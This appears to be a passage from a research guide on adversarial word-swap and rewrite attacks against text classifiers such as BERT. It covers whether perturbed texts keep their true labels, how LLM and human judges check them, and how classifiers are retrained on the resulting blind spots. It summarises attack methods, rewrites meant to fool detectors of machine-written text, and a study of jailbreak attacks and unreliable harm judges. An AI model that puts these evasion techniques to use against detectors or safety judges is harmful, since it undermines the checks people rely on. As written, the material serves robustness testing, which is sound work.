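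The word cut-off lowered the success rate on IMDB the most. Removing it brought the rate back up to 87.1 percent. Removing the sentence cut-off raised the rate to 45.0 percent, and removing the grammar check raised it only to 15.0 percent.

Some very small edits still flipped BERT's prediction. Changing "film" to "films" turned the prediction from negative to positive in a review that advises readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack. But out of 1,000 correctly classified IMDB reviews, these settings would leave a tester with about 139 flips to examine instead of 850. Many of the discarded texts would have kept their labels, because Morris and colleagues chose the cut-offs to preserve meaning, not just the label.

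Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) were harsher in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, concluding that between 96 and 99 percent of successful texts from four attacks do not preserve meaning. They based this figure on ratings of single word swaps, not whole texts. Workers saw an 11-word fragment before and after a swap and rated from 1 to 7 whether the change kept the fragment's meaning. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). Of 100 swaps from each attack, 24 were valid for TextFooler, 13 for PWWS, 7 for BERT-Attack and 3 for BAE.

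The researchers then counted an altered text as valid only if every swap in it was valid. If a share p of swaps is valid and the swaps are independent, the share of valid texts is

Σᵢ P(i) · pⁱ,

where P(i) is the probability that the attack changes i words. With p = 0.24, a text with one swap has a 24 percent chance of being valid. The chance falls to about 6 percent with two swaps (0.24²) and 1.4 percent with three (0.24³). After weighting these chances by how many words TextFooler actually changed, they estimated that about 4 percent of its texts were valid. The estimate for BAE was about 1 percent.

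Hauser and colleagues admit that swaps are not independent, because each one affects the choice of the next. They think the true share of valid texts is below the estimated 4 percent, partly because a reader who sees several changes is less likely to accept the result. But the share could also be higher if good swaps cluster in the same texts, for instance where the seed uses common words with close synonyms. If every text had either all good swaps or all bad ones, 24 percent would be valid however many words changed. The sample is also small, and 24 passes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16 to 32 percent. Their broad conclusion that TextFooler rarely keeps the exact meaning when it changes several words seems right, but 4 percent is only a rough estimate.

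### How a text can lose its meaning and keep its label

The two kinds of result are compatible because a text can lose its exact meaning and stay in the same class. Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022) show this most clearly in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, because they had people judge both sentiment and meaning for the same texts. They took 100 altered Yelp reviews from each of three attacks and collected six responses for each review. Their own attack, PLAT, replaces whole phrases and filters out replacements more typical of another class. With PLAT, 77.1 percent of texts kept the original sentiment but only 39.8 percent kept the original meaning. For CLARE, the figures were 49.8 and 33.3 percent.

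Asthana and colleagues print in full several attacks on one film review, which show the different outcomes. The review ends by saying the film leaves viewers "dissatisfied", and the classifier XLNet correctly labelled the review negative. Each attack changed that word, and some changed others too, until XLNet labelled the review positive. The last two columns give the most natural reading of the new word.

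| Attack | "Dissatisfied" becomes | Confidence in "positive" | Meaning of the word kept? | True label kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | "dissatAsfied" | 0.601 | Yes | Yes |
| FGA | "displeased" | 0.962 | Nearly | Yes |
| TextFooler | "incensed" | 0.741 | No | Yes |
| BAE | "satisfied" | 0.844 | No | No |
| PSO | "dazzling" | 0.948 | No | Probably not |

"Incensed" is much stronger than "dissatisfied", so a careful worker would say that the meaning has changed. But a viewer incensed by a film has not enjoyed it, so the classifier's confident answer of "positive" is still an error. Hauser and colleagues would probably have counted this swap as invalid, though it is useful to a tester.

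The ratings that Dyrmishi and colleagues collected fit this pattern. People gave the altered texts an average of only 2.11 out of 4 for keeping their meaning. Attacks that preserved meaning better usually preserved the label better too, but an attack by Kuleshov and colleagues scored only 2.09 for meaning and still kept the label in 86.8 percent of cases. Changing more words also lowered the meaning ratings but had no measurable effect on how often people gave the original label. The steep decline that Hauser and colleagues calculate for each extra swap therefore may not apply to labels, which is mildly encouraging for a tester who keeps editing after the first flip to get a more confident error.

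A perturbation can also keep a text's meaning but change its true label, as when "why" becomes "wherefore" in a task that dates the English. One attack that Lei and colleagues tested rewrites whole texts in the style of tweets, the Bible, poetry, Shakespeare or song lyrics. A perfect rewrite would leave a positive restaurant review positive, but it would change the true label in any task that sorts texts by style or period. Classifiers that detect machine-written text have the same problem. If a language model rewrites a person's essay, the meaning may stay the same, but the wording is no longer the person's. For tasks like these, a high meaning score doesn't show that the true label is unchanged.

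### How wording and length shift the ratings

TextFooler appears in four of these studies, and the table sets out what people actually saw.

| Study | What people saw | What they judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Seed and altered text, changes highlighted | Whether the changes kept the meaning | 3.28 out of 5 |
| Hauser and colleagues | An 11-word fragment before and after one swap | Whether the change kept the meaning | 24% of swaps valid; about 4% of texts by calculation |
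| Dyrmishi and colleagues | One text of up to 50 words | Positive or negative | 85.9% given the original label |
| Asthana and colleagues | One text, sometimes several hundred words long | Sentiment or toxicity from 1 to 5 | 41–54% kept on sentiment, 74–82% on abuse |

Asking people how similar two texts are tends to make perturbations look better than they are. Morris and colleagues advise against using Mechanical Turk's ready-made form for rating sentence similarity. People tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the one word that differs reverses the meaning. Hauser and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with long documents, because workers who see two nearly identical pages will not bother to look for the differences. Both groups therefore made the changed words easy to see.

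Ratings also depend on how much context workers see. When Hauser and colleagues showed workers pairs of words without the surrounding text and asked whether one could generally replace the other, PWWS averaged 3.83 out of 7. It averaged only 2.70 when workers saw the surrounding text. PWWS takes synonyms from a dictionary, and many of them fit a different sense of the original word. TextFooler's average fell less, from 3.88 to 3.47.

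Asthana and colleagues found that labels survived only slightly more often in long texts than in short ones. The rate was 52.4 percent on IMDB, where reviews average 231 words, and 50.7 percent on the short film-review texts, which average 19. A long review usually gives its verdict more than once, which might help its label survive, but an attack also has to change more words to flip the classifier's prediction, and this may cancel out the advantage. The scoring problems described above could also be hiding a real difference.

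*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) adds that rates depend on the instructions, the dataset and how strict the judges are. A percentage from one study is therefore a poor benchmark for another, and comparisons between attacks within the same study are more reliable.

### Why the task matters

Loose synonyms do fairly little harm in sentiment analysis, because "displeased", "annoyed" and "incensed" all belong to the same class. Abusive comments seem even more likely to keep their label, probably because many contain several insults. In one comment that Asthana and colleagues attacked, a character edit turned "moron" into "moon", but the writer also called people fools with small or no brains, so the comment was still clearly abusive. A short film review contains fewer other signs of its label, so changing one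 word can reverse the verdict, as when an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic".

Topic labels may also survive perturbation fairly well. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether texts from word-swapping attacks were still consistent with their originals. The share judged consistent ranged from 61 to 66 percent across five attacks on film reviews, and from 76 to 82 percent across three of those attacks on news items. These judgements come from a language model, so they are weaker evidence than people's answers.

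Loose synonyms are much more likely to change the true label in inference and paraphrase tasks. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether "A boy is running through the park" implies "A boy is running", which it does. If an attack changes "running" to "moving" in the first sentence, most readers would still find that sentence similar to the original, but the boy might now be walking, so the second sentence no longer follows.

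Changing one word can also change a question's true label. Roth and colleagues attacked a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. In a question about getting free technical information, two word-swapping attacks changed "How can I get" to "When can I get", and the classifier's prediction changed from description to number, a class that includes dates. The researchers list this as a successful attack, but the new prediction was correct because the new question asks for a date.

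Morris and colleagues attacked classifiers on two inference datasets but collected no meaning ratings for those texts. Lei and colleagues also attacked classifiers on two inference datasets, but limited their human evaluation to Yelp reviews. TextFooler's 85.9 percent comes from short sentiment texts, so it may not hold for inference.

### Rewrites by language models

Roth and colleagues trained a paraphrasing model to fool a classifier by rewarding it for lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct class. A rewrite received no reward if it failed any of several automatic checks, including one for contradicting the seed and one for sentence similarity. Three of the researchers judged rewrites of 41 sentences from financial news, without knowing which method had produced each one. The trained model kept the true label in 59 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for a word-editing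 attack.

Before this training, the paraphrasing model kept the true label every time, although it fooled the classifier on only 18 of the 41 seeds. Training made its attacks about eight times as successful on this dataset, but they also changed the true label considerably more often. Changing a text's true class is an easy way to change a good classifier's prediction, and the automatic checks did not fully prevent it.

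Human studies from 2025 and 2026 that measure how often LLM rewrites keep the true label are hard to find. Several studies asked people related questions. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-technology researchers judged whether 282 rewritten claims were consistent in meaning with the originals. In *SPARTA* (2025), its researchers judged whether 310 pairs of image-model prompts were paraphrases. Neither task involved assigning a class to the rewritten text.

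In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), three annotators checked 300 rewrites meant to fool detectors of machine-written text, and at least 92 percent were fluent and still on topic. That is a good result for writing quality, but a text's topic does not show whether a machine wrote it. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) has a similar problem. People rated rewritten statements meant to fool a lie detector, but whether a statement is deceptive depends on what its writer believed, which a reader cannot establish from the wording.

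*AtomEval* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. It re-examines rewritten claims from fact-checking tests and finds that ordinary success rates can be much too high because they count rewrites that changed the claim. In one example about when something was filmed, a rewrite by the small model Mistral-7B changed the claim about time, while one by GPT-4.1 preserved it. Both rewrites were fluent and fooled the fact-checking system. A stronger model may therefore preserve the true label more often, but one example is not enough to estimate how much more often.

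The high rates for abusive comments probably do not apply to rewriting, because language models often soften such texts, as they did in the attacks described earlier. *From Insight to Exploit* reports the same effect when a model merely rewords each text before classification as a defence. The researchers attribute this to safety training, which makes the models less likely to produce toxic text. For this kind of task, a tester should expect rewriting to change the true label more often than the figures from Asthana and colleagues suggest.

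### Confident flips may do worse than average

Dyrmishi et al. and Asthana et al. sampled from all successful flips and did not report how often texts kept their true label at different confidence levels. A tester looking for blind spots keeps only the confident flips. The true label may have changed more often in these, because an edit like "sad" to "glad" can change it, and a good classifier is usually confident in the new label.

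As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack produces 1,000 flips and 150 of them have lost their original label. If 60 percent of those 150 score at least 0.9, that gives 90 confident flips. If 20 percent of the other 850 score that high, that gives another 170. Flips that lost their label then make up 15 percent of all flips but about 35 percent (90 out of 260) of the confident ones.

Morris and colleagues report ten randomly chosen attacks on film reviews. TextFooler changed BERT's prediction in nine of them, and in three of those BERT's confidence in the new label was at least 0.65. The highest confidence by far, 0.998, came after TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which arguably turns a complaint into faint praise. With the tightened settings, only one attack succeeded, by replacing "clever bits" with "clever traits". That edit clearly keeps the true label, but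 BERT's confidence in its wrong answer was only 0.569.

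## Checking the label of each perturbed text

Published rates of label preservation vary too much for a tester to reuse one, so each search needs its own check. The tester only has to check the apparent high-confidence errors, which are the altered texts that the classifier confidently gives a label other than the seed's. The following procedure is enough for most searches.

1. Run automatic filters over the apparent errors to remove texts that are clearly broken.
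2. Give each remaining text, or a random sample if there are too many, to two people who work independently. They see the altered text and the definitions of the classes, but not the seed, the seed's label or the classifier's prediction. They may answer "unclear".
3. If the two disagree, ask a third person who has not seen their answers.
4. Take the answer that at least two people gave, and compare it with the seed's label and the prediction.

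| People's label for the altered text | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the seed's | The error is real | Keep it |
| Same as the classifier's prediction | False alarm: the edit changed the true label | Remove it from the count |
| A third class | The classifier is wrong, but the edit also changed the true label | Relabel it and count it separately |
| "Unclear", or no two people agree | The text has no settled true label | Discard it |

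### What automatic filters catch and miss

A similarity filter, like the one in TextFooler, catches edits that change the subject but can miss small edits that reverse the meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get similar vectors. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", and 0.98 to its negation.

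However, embeddings can register negation when word overlap is taken into account. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that people usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In its data, reversals shared about 72 percent of their words with the original, and faithful restatements shared about 6 percent. The reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons. In a design that accounted for word overlap, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36. A similarity score may therefore help rank word swaps that change about the same share of a text, but a single threshold for both word swaps and full rewrites is likely to pass reversals and reject good rewrites.

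In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite claims using persuasion techniques such as slogans and appeals to authority. They decided against a similarity filter because a rewrite can keep the claim's label and still score low on similarity. One false claim, rewritten as a slogan, was still false but scored only 0.45 on BERTScore, which compares the word vectors of two texts.

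An entailment filter uses a model that decides whether one text follows from another. The tester runs it in both directions and keeps the altered text only if each version implies the other. This can catch negations and opposites that a similarity score misses, but it also rejects many texts that keep their label, because it requires both versions to mean the same thing. For example, a swap between "incensed" and "dissatisfied" keeps a film review negative, but the filter would reject it because a dissatisfied viewer need not be incensed. For sentiment and topic tasks, it is better to reject only texts that contradict the seed.

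Entailment models have blind spots too. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) on a standard entailment dataset and looked for shortcuts in both. They had GPT-4o remove a suspected cue from a pair of texts without changing the correct answer, then measured how the model's probabilities changed. Both models leaned towards "entailment" when the two texts shared many words. A text with one swapped word shares nearly all its words with its seed, so this shortcut biases the filter towards approving the texts that most need checking.

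A grammar checker removes garbled sentences but keeps fluent ones whose meaning has been reversed, such as when "fresh pulp" replaces "rotten pulp". It also rejects most of DeepWordBug's output, so testers should switch it off for that attack.

The last common filter is a second classifier for the same task. If it still gives the altered text the seed's label, the true label probably has not changed. But this filter discards every error that both classifiers make, and shared weaknesses may be the most important ones to find.

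Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the *Adversarial GLUE* test set from 14 kinds of attack. To find shared weaknesses, they kept only altered texts that fooled three different models. But a text whose true label has changed will appear to fool every good classifier, so this rule probably raises the share of false alarms. They also dropped word-level edits that changed more than 15 percent of the words. Human checking was still essential, because at least four of five annotators agreed on the original label for only about 10 percent of the generated texts.

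| Filter | Good at catching | Often misses | Often rejects wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Texts that change the subject | Negations and opposites | Free rewrites that keep the label |
| Entailment both ways | Contradictions and added claims | Small changes between texts that share most words | Stronger or weaker wording in the same class |
| Grammar checker | Garbled sentences | Fluent reversals | Misspellings |
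| Second classifier | Obvious changes of class | Changes that it also fails to notice | Errors that both classifiers make |

An attack can score well on automatic measures and still produce very poor texts. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes one such attack. Human reviewers found that 7 percent of its sampled texts kept their meaning, 63 percent changed it and 30 percent were nonsense. Some of the 63 percent may have kept their label, but a tester would want to check them before counting them.

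Filters therefore work best as a quick first pass with loose settings. Having people label about 50 of the rejected texts is also worthwhile, because otherwise the tester cannot know how many real errors a filter threw away.

### Labelling without seeing the seed

Annotators who see the seed may overlook a changed word or, when in doubt, assume that the label still holds. To prevent this anchoring, Leite and colleagues hid the original claim and gave the annotator only the rewritten claim and the evidence needed to judge it. Knowing the classifier's prediction could have the opposite effect and bias annotators toward deciding that the label has changed.

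Xu and colleagues had crowd workers judge meaning and label separately in the same study. Workers saw both versions of a text when judging whether one paraphrased the other, but only the altered version when labeling its sentiment as "positive", "negative" or "cannot tell". They had to score at least 80 percent on a ten-question quiz to take part, and one in every ten questions after that was a control question. TextFooler's texts were the most similar to their originals, but the researchers' own method was the best at keeping the sentiment.

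The "unclear" option keeps lucky guesses from being counted as preserved labels. Leite and colleagues had a trained annotator mark 690 rewritten claims, 30 for each of 23 persuasion techniques, as true, false or impossible to verify. Overall, about 73 percent kept their label. Most of the rest had become too vague to verify, and few had gone from true to false or the reverse. Of the claims rewritten as appeals to fear, 93 percent were unverifiable. If the annotator had been forced to choose between true and false, many of these would have matched the original label by luck.

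They then dropped the eight techniques that had kept the label in 80 percent of cases or fewer, and the remaining 15 had a rate of 90.2 percent. Dropping bad techniques is sensible, but 30 texts per technique is a small sample for identifying them. They dropped "appeal to time", which kept the label in 24 of 30 texts, but retained "name calling", which kept it in 25. The 90.2 percent is also slightly inflated because it comes from the same texts they used to choose the techniques. A fresh sample would give a fairer figure.

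Each batch should mix unaltered texts with the altered ones, as in the experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, to show how often people disagree with the original labels even when the text hasn't changed. The most useful unaltered texts are the seeds whose altered versions the classifier appears to misclassify, because they also reveal wrong seed labels. Nobody should label both versions of the same text.

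### What 100 random texts can show

Lippmann and colleagues inspected 100 random altered texts by hand and found none whose true label had changed. They took this as confirmation that their perturbations were faithful. It is useful evidence, but a fair number of the remaining altered texts could still have changed labels.

If a share p of all the altered texts had changed label, the chance of drawing 100 without a single changed label would be

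(1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

This equals 0.05 when p is about 0.0295. A true rate of 3 percent would therefore produce a clean sample about one time in 20, so the inspection rules out only rates above about 3 percent at 95 percent confidence. For any clean sample of n texts, the upper limit at this confidence level is approximately 3/n, so ruling out rates above 1 percent takes a clean sample of about 300 texts.

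That limit applies to all the altered texts combined. Lippmann and colleagues used three tasks and two perturbation methods, so 100 texts spread evenly over the six combinations would give about 17 for each. If a sample of 17 had no wrong labels, the true error rate for that combination could still be as high as 16 percent. One combination, such as word swaps on the question-answering task, could therefore have a much higher error rate than the rest without being detected.

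A more serious problem is that the inspected texts were a random sample of altered texts, while the study's main results are counts of high-confidence errors. TextFooler produced a high-confidence error on only about 15 percent of the film reviews, so a random hundred altered reviews would contain about 15 apparent high-confidence errors. If none of those 15 had a changed label, the rate of changed labels among all such errors could still be 18 percent.

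### Why the sample should come from the high-confidence errors

As the previous section explained, changed labels can be more common among confident flips than among all flips. The gap is usually even wider between confident flips and all altered texts. In an invented example, a perturbation method alters 1,000 texts and changes the true label of 30. The classifier gives 24 of those 30 their new, correct label with high confidence, but the program records them as errors because the new label differs from the seed's. The classifier gets 97 of the other 970 texts wrong with high confidence. The true label therefore changed in 24 of the 121 recorded high-confidence errors, or about 20%, compared with 3% of all altered texts.

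| | Texts | Apparent high-confidence errors | Real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label changed | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| True label kept | 970 | 97 | 97 |
| Total | 1,000 | 121 | 97 |

Only 3 percent of the 1,000 altered texts changed label, but 24 of the 121 apparent errors, about 20 percent, are false because their labels changed. A random sample of 100 from all the altered texts would contain about three changed labels on average, and none about one time in 25. A random sample of 100 from the apparent errors would take the same amount of labelling and contain about 20.

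In general, let r be the share of altered texts whose true label changed, a the share of those that the classifier confidently gets right, and e the share of the other texts that it confidently gets wrong. With two classes, the false share of the apparent errors is

ra / (ra + (1 − r)e).

The share of false alarms rises as the classifier improves. If the classifier in the example made 20 real high-confidence errors instead of 97, the same 24 false alarms would make up 55 percent of the total. So a label check that was adequate for a weak classifier may be inadequate for a better one, even with the same perturbation method.

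There is some direct evidence that confident flips are less likely than others to keep the true label. When Xu and colleagues trained their text generator without a limit on confidence, two annotators agreed with the original sentiment for only 12 percent of a small sample of its texts. When the researchers moved the target closer to the decision boundary, the figure rose to 46 percent. The gain came from having fewer texts that were too unreadable for the annotators to judge, which fell from 80 to 44 percent. The share of texts with the opposite sentiment barely changed, going from 8 to 10 percent.

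*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that labels in ordinary datasets were more likely to be wrong when a language model contradicted them with high confidence than with low confidence. Likewise, when a classifier contradicts the label an altered text inherited from its seed, the classifier's confidence is some evidence that the label is wrong.

Selecting the most damaging of several versions has a similar effect. Leite and colleagues tested an attacker who has all 15 rewrites of a claim and uses the one that most raises the probability of the wrong answer. Accuracy on one dataset fell to between 13 and 16 percent, even with the correct evidence supplied. But if each rewrite has about a 10 percent chance of losing its label, independently of the others, then 79 percent of claims have at least one rewrite that lost its label. The attacker may well pick that rewrite, since a vague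 claim is hard to classify correctly. The 90.2 percent rate came from a random sample of rewrites, so it does not apply to the attacker's selections.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that labels or scores texts in place of a human annotator. Many researchers now use one to check the labels of perturbed texts because it costs little and can read thousands of texts in a day.

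In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well such judges notice changed labels. They had five language models edit news items, film reviews and inference pairs to try to change the true label, then had fifteen judge models classify the results. Ninety native English speakers labelled samples of 45 texts for each editing model, method and dataset. They saw only the edited text and the possible labels, and at least two people labelled each text. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

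The researchers counted how often each kind of judge came closest to the human results and how often it came furthest from them. Judges from a different model family than the editor, with no extra training on the dataset, came closest about twice as often as furthest (a ratio of 2.17). The ratio was only 0.54 for BERT and RoBERTa versions trained on the dataset, even though they had some of the highest scores on the ordinary test sets. In one group of 45 news items, people judged that 80 percent had changed topic, while BERT's label changed for only 31 percent. Using a second classifier of this kind to check labels would therefore let through many texts whose true label had changed.

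Even the best judges differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average. This figure compares the share of texts with a changed label, so it does not show how often a judge and people disagreed about the same text. A judge that missed as many real label changes as it wrongly reported could match the human rate exactly and still be wrong about many texts. Some of the gap may also be noise, because with only 45 texts, chance alone can move a rate by about 14 points in either direction.

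The human labels have weaknesses too. People said that every sampled edit to an inference pair had changed the label, for all five models and both editing methods. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed them. The instructions may have added to the problem, since they described the texts as explanations of a model's behaviour. Some texts also had no good label. In one, a model had added stock-market terms to a baseball report, so that a pitcher "struck out 14 deals", and the right label is probably "unclear".

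These edits were meant to change the label, whereas a search for blind spots tries to keep it. Ravuru and Srivastava studied a closer case, testing six models as judges on 1,350 inference pairs. Human annotators had disagreed on many of the pairs. The judges had to accept correct labels and reject wrong ones. Five models scored between 79.5 and 81.6 percent, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 66.7 percent. Most of the six models rejected more than a quarter of the correct labels.

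The results on ordinary texts were better. One graduate-level reviewer checked 100 edited texts that the researchers' judge, Qwen3-32B, had accepted. The original label was still correct for 45 of 50 inference pairs and 49 of 50 online comments. The five inference failures were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely". But the researchers made these edits to remove particular cues and did not select them for fooling a classifier, so the rates are probably lower among confident flips. The reviewer also checked only accepted texts, so the results don't measure how many good ones the judge rejected.

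*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result for automatic judges that decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight chatbots, using 100 harmful requests. One judge flagged answers as harmful, and people rated more than 6,000 of these from 1 to 5. Four other judges rated the same answers. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50 percent, the four judges' accuracy was mostly between 45 and 60 percent.

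The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. For some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so voting did not solve the problem. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* found that combining several models and prompts improved label quality, but it studied ordinary datasets. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence that a label is correct when an attack has produced the texts.

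The audit's accuracy figures do not carry over to label checking. Deciding whether a long answer complies with a harmful request is harder than deciding whether a short review is positive. The audit also looked only at answers that one judge had already accepted, which would make the test harder for any judge with similar weaknesses. That design does resemble a search for blind spots, though, because both keep the texts on which some model gave a particular verdict. Three of its lessons seem to transfer:

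- Test the judge on the apparent errors from the search, since good agreement with people on ordinary texts may not last.
- Keep the judge out of the search. If a rewriting program keeps trying until a similarity checker approves, the same checker cannot then give an independent verdict.
- Correct the count for the judge's mistakes. The audit multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of the judge's "harmful" verdicts that people confirmed. In one comparison, the attack that had looked strongest became the weakest.

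A correction to the judge's error count should cover the texts it rejects as well as those it confirms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge confirms 800 of 1,000 apparent errors and rejects 200. People check 100 texts from each group and find 92 real errors among the confirmed texts and 30 among the rejected ones. The best estimate of the total is 800 × 0.92 + 200 × 0.30 = 796. The judge's count of 800 is close to this because the roughly 64 false errors it confirmed nearly cancel the roughly 60 real ones it rejected.

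The judge, like the human reviewers, should not see the expected label. Ravuru and Srivastava leave it out of the prompt and have the judge classify the text afresh, and a program then compares the result with the expected label. The safest judge comes from a different model family than both the rewriting model and the target. A judge related to the target may share its blind spots and treat real errors as false alarms.

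*Is it my preference?* (2026) offers a good test of whether a judge is reliable enough. Two annotators independently relabelled 200 of the judge's decisions on one task, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge's labels matched the settled labels 90 percent of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 88.5 percent of the time. The task did not involve perturbed texts, but the same comparison works for any labelling task. If a judge's labels match people's labels much less often than people agree with each other, the judge should only be used to sort texts for human review.

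### How many texts and annotators, and what to report

Labeling every apparent error is simplest when there are no more than about 300. For a larger set, a random sample of 200 is usually enough to estimate the share that are false. If 20 percent of the sample is false, the margin of error is about 6 points, versus 8 for a sample of 100 and 4 for a sample of 400. To compare perturbation methods or tasks, the tester needs a sample of this size for each. If the search produced several versions of one seed, only one should go into the sample, since they are likely to share a fault.

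Checking a sample of the altered texts estimates the false alarm rate but doesn't show which unchecked texts are false alarms. Someone should therefore check each altered text before it is shown as an example of a blind spot or added to training data.

Two annotators per text, with a third to settle disagreements, are a reasonable minimum. If each person mislabels 11 percent of texts, as the results for unaltered reviews in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest, and their mistakes are independent, about 3 percent of the final labels will be wrong. The first two annotators will disagree on about one text in five, so 200 texts need about 440 labels. At 30 seconds per label, the time Xu and colleagues allowed for short reviews, the work takes under four hours and costs about $44 at the $12 an hour that Lippmann and colleagues paid. Controls and longer texts add to the time and cost.

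Annotators' mistakes are not fully independent, because some texts mislead almost everyone. For inference, paraphrase and specialist topics, two trained annotators are probably better than five casual ones. Lippmann and colleagues found that several of their survey participants had not fully understood the question-answering task.

A report on the search should give the number of texts altered, the number of apparent high-confidence errors, and how many of those each filter removed. It should describe how the tester drew the sample of texts to label and give, separately for each perturbation method, the number of labelled texts with each of the four outcomes in the first table. It should also include the agreement between annotators, the results for the unaltered controls and, if a language model labelled any texts, the model's exact version and its agreement with people. For the invented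 search of 1,000 texts, the main result would be that people labelled all 121 apparent high-confidence errors and found that 97 were real and 24 were false alarms.

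## From single errors to blind spots, and retraining on them

If a search ends with 97 confirmed high-confidence errors, the tester has to do two things before calling any group of them a blind spot: identify a feature the texts share, and show that the classifier also gets other texts with that feature wrong. The developer can then write training texts that target the feature. Lippmann and colleagues tested a method of this kind, in which either people or a large language model explains the errors and writes the new texts.

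### From an error to new training texts

The method has five steps.

1. **Collect errors.** Run TextFooler or DeepWordBug on a validation set (labelled texts kept out of training) and keep the high-confidence errors.
2. **Abstraction.** Show a person or a language model the seed and the altered text, and ask for a hypothesis about why the classifier failed. The hypothesis should also cover similar errors.
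3. **Extrapolation.** Show the same pair with the first hypothesis, and ask for a different possible cause on the same topic. The aim is to reach blind spots that the search has not found.
4. **Generation.** For each hypothesis, ask for a new text in the style of the dataset, together with its label.
5. **Retraining.** Add the new texts to the original training data and train the classifier again. Then attack it afresh on a separate test set and count the high-confidence errors.

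Lippmann and colleagues print the answers that one person and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave at the middle steps for the film review in which "haphazard" became "thoughtless". GPT-3.5 Turbo is the OpenAI model they used as the writer.

| Step | Person | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | "Haphazard" can be intentional, while "thoughtless" suggests an unwillingness to try | The new adjective changes how the director's skill comes across |
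| New text | The scenes felt slapped together by a director who had the skill but didn't bother | *Skyward Dreams* had potential, but its use of stock footage feels thoughtless |
| Extrapolation | Other swaps may mislead the classifier, such as "evil" for "bad" | The word "hypocrite" may have caused the error |
| New text | The computer effects were "straight up evil" and ruined the immersion | The hero of *The Final Betrayal* preaches loyalty but betrays his friends |

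These hypotheses are guesses. The person explains how the two adjectives differ for a human reader, which does little to explain why a classifier would take one of them as praise. GPT-3.5's hypothesis uses the word "hypocrite", which does not occur in the printed passage. The published abstraction prompt may be part of the problem, because it includes the two texts and the task name but omits the true label and the classifier's answer. The model has to guess which way the classifier went wrong. Adding both labels to the prompt would take almost no extra work.

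A reader might well label the last text in the table "unclear", because it describes a dishonest character without saying whether the film is any good. The writer of each text also supplies its label, and the automatic checks cover only length (at least 40 characters) and similarity to existing training texts, so a wrong label can pass. People who have not seen the intended label should therefore classify at least a sample of the new texts, as with altered texts.

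### Testing a hypothesis before retraining

Lippmann and colleagues judge their hypotheses together, by retraining the classifier and counting its errors. A tester can check a single hypothesis with less work by using a substitution test. To test "thoughtless", the tester takes 50 negative reviews that the classifier gets right, each containing a word such as "careless" or "sloppy", and replaces that word with "thoughtless". For comparison, the tester repeats the substitutions with another uncommon negative word. If 20 of the 50 reviews become high-confidence errors with "thoughtless" and only three do with the other word, that is good evidence of a blind spot. If three do with each word, the original error probably depended on something else in the review where it occurred.

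Explaining errors one pair at a time also produces many overlapping hypotheses. Song, Razdan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Generalization Patterns*, group the explanations first. Their system, PaDA-Agent, uses a language model to describe the likely cause of each validation error and converts the descriptions into vectors. A clustering program sorts 50 of them into between two and ten groups, and the language model then summarises each group as one pattern of failure. This can group errors that share a cause but few words. However, if the model gives the same stock reason for many unrelated errors, the groups will look coherent without reflecting real causes, so the substitution test is still worth running.

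Adding training texts can also teach the classifier a false pattern. If every added review containing "thoughtless" is negative, the classifier may learn that the word always signals a bad review, and then misclassify praise for a film about a thoughtless young man. To guard against this, the instructions in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) call for several kinds of variant of each failure. A "positive" variant needs the same correction as the original. In the running example, it could be another complaint about thoughtless editing. A "negative" variant looks similar but should not trigger the correction, and could be the praise for the film about the young man. A "boundary" variant changes a key condition so that the right answer changes too, and could be a review saying that the editing is "never thoughtless".

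### The main experiment

Lippmann and colleagues used three two-class tasks: judging the sentiment of IMDB film reviews, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). For each task they trained two classifiers, BERT with 110 million parameters and Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion, and attacked each one with TextFooler and DeepWordBug, giving twelve combinations of task, classifier and attack. The new texts amounted to 2 percent of each training set, or 73 for MRPC, 500 for IMDB and 2,095 for QNLI. Half came from abstraction and half from extrapolation.

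Relabelling, a simpler method based on work by Han and colleagues, served as a comparison. It adds the high-confidence errors from the validation set to the training data with their correct labels, within the same 2 percent limit. Nobody has to explain the errors or write anything.

The table gives the fall in high-confidence errors in percent, averaged over the two attacks.

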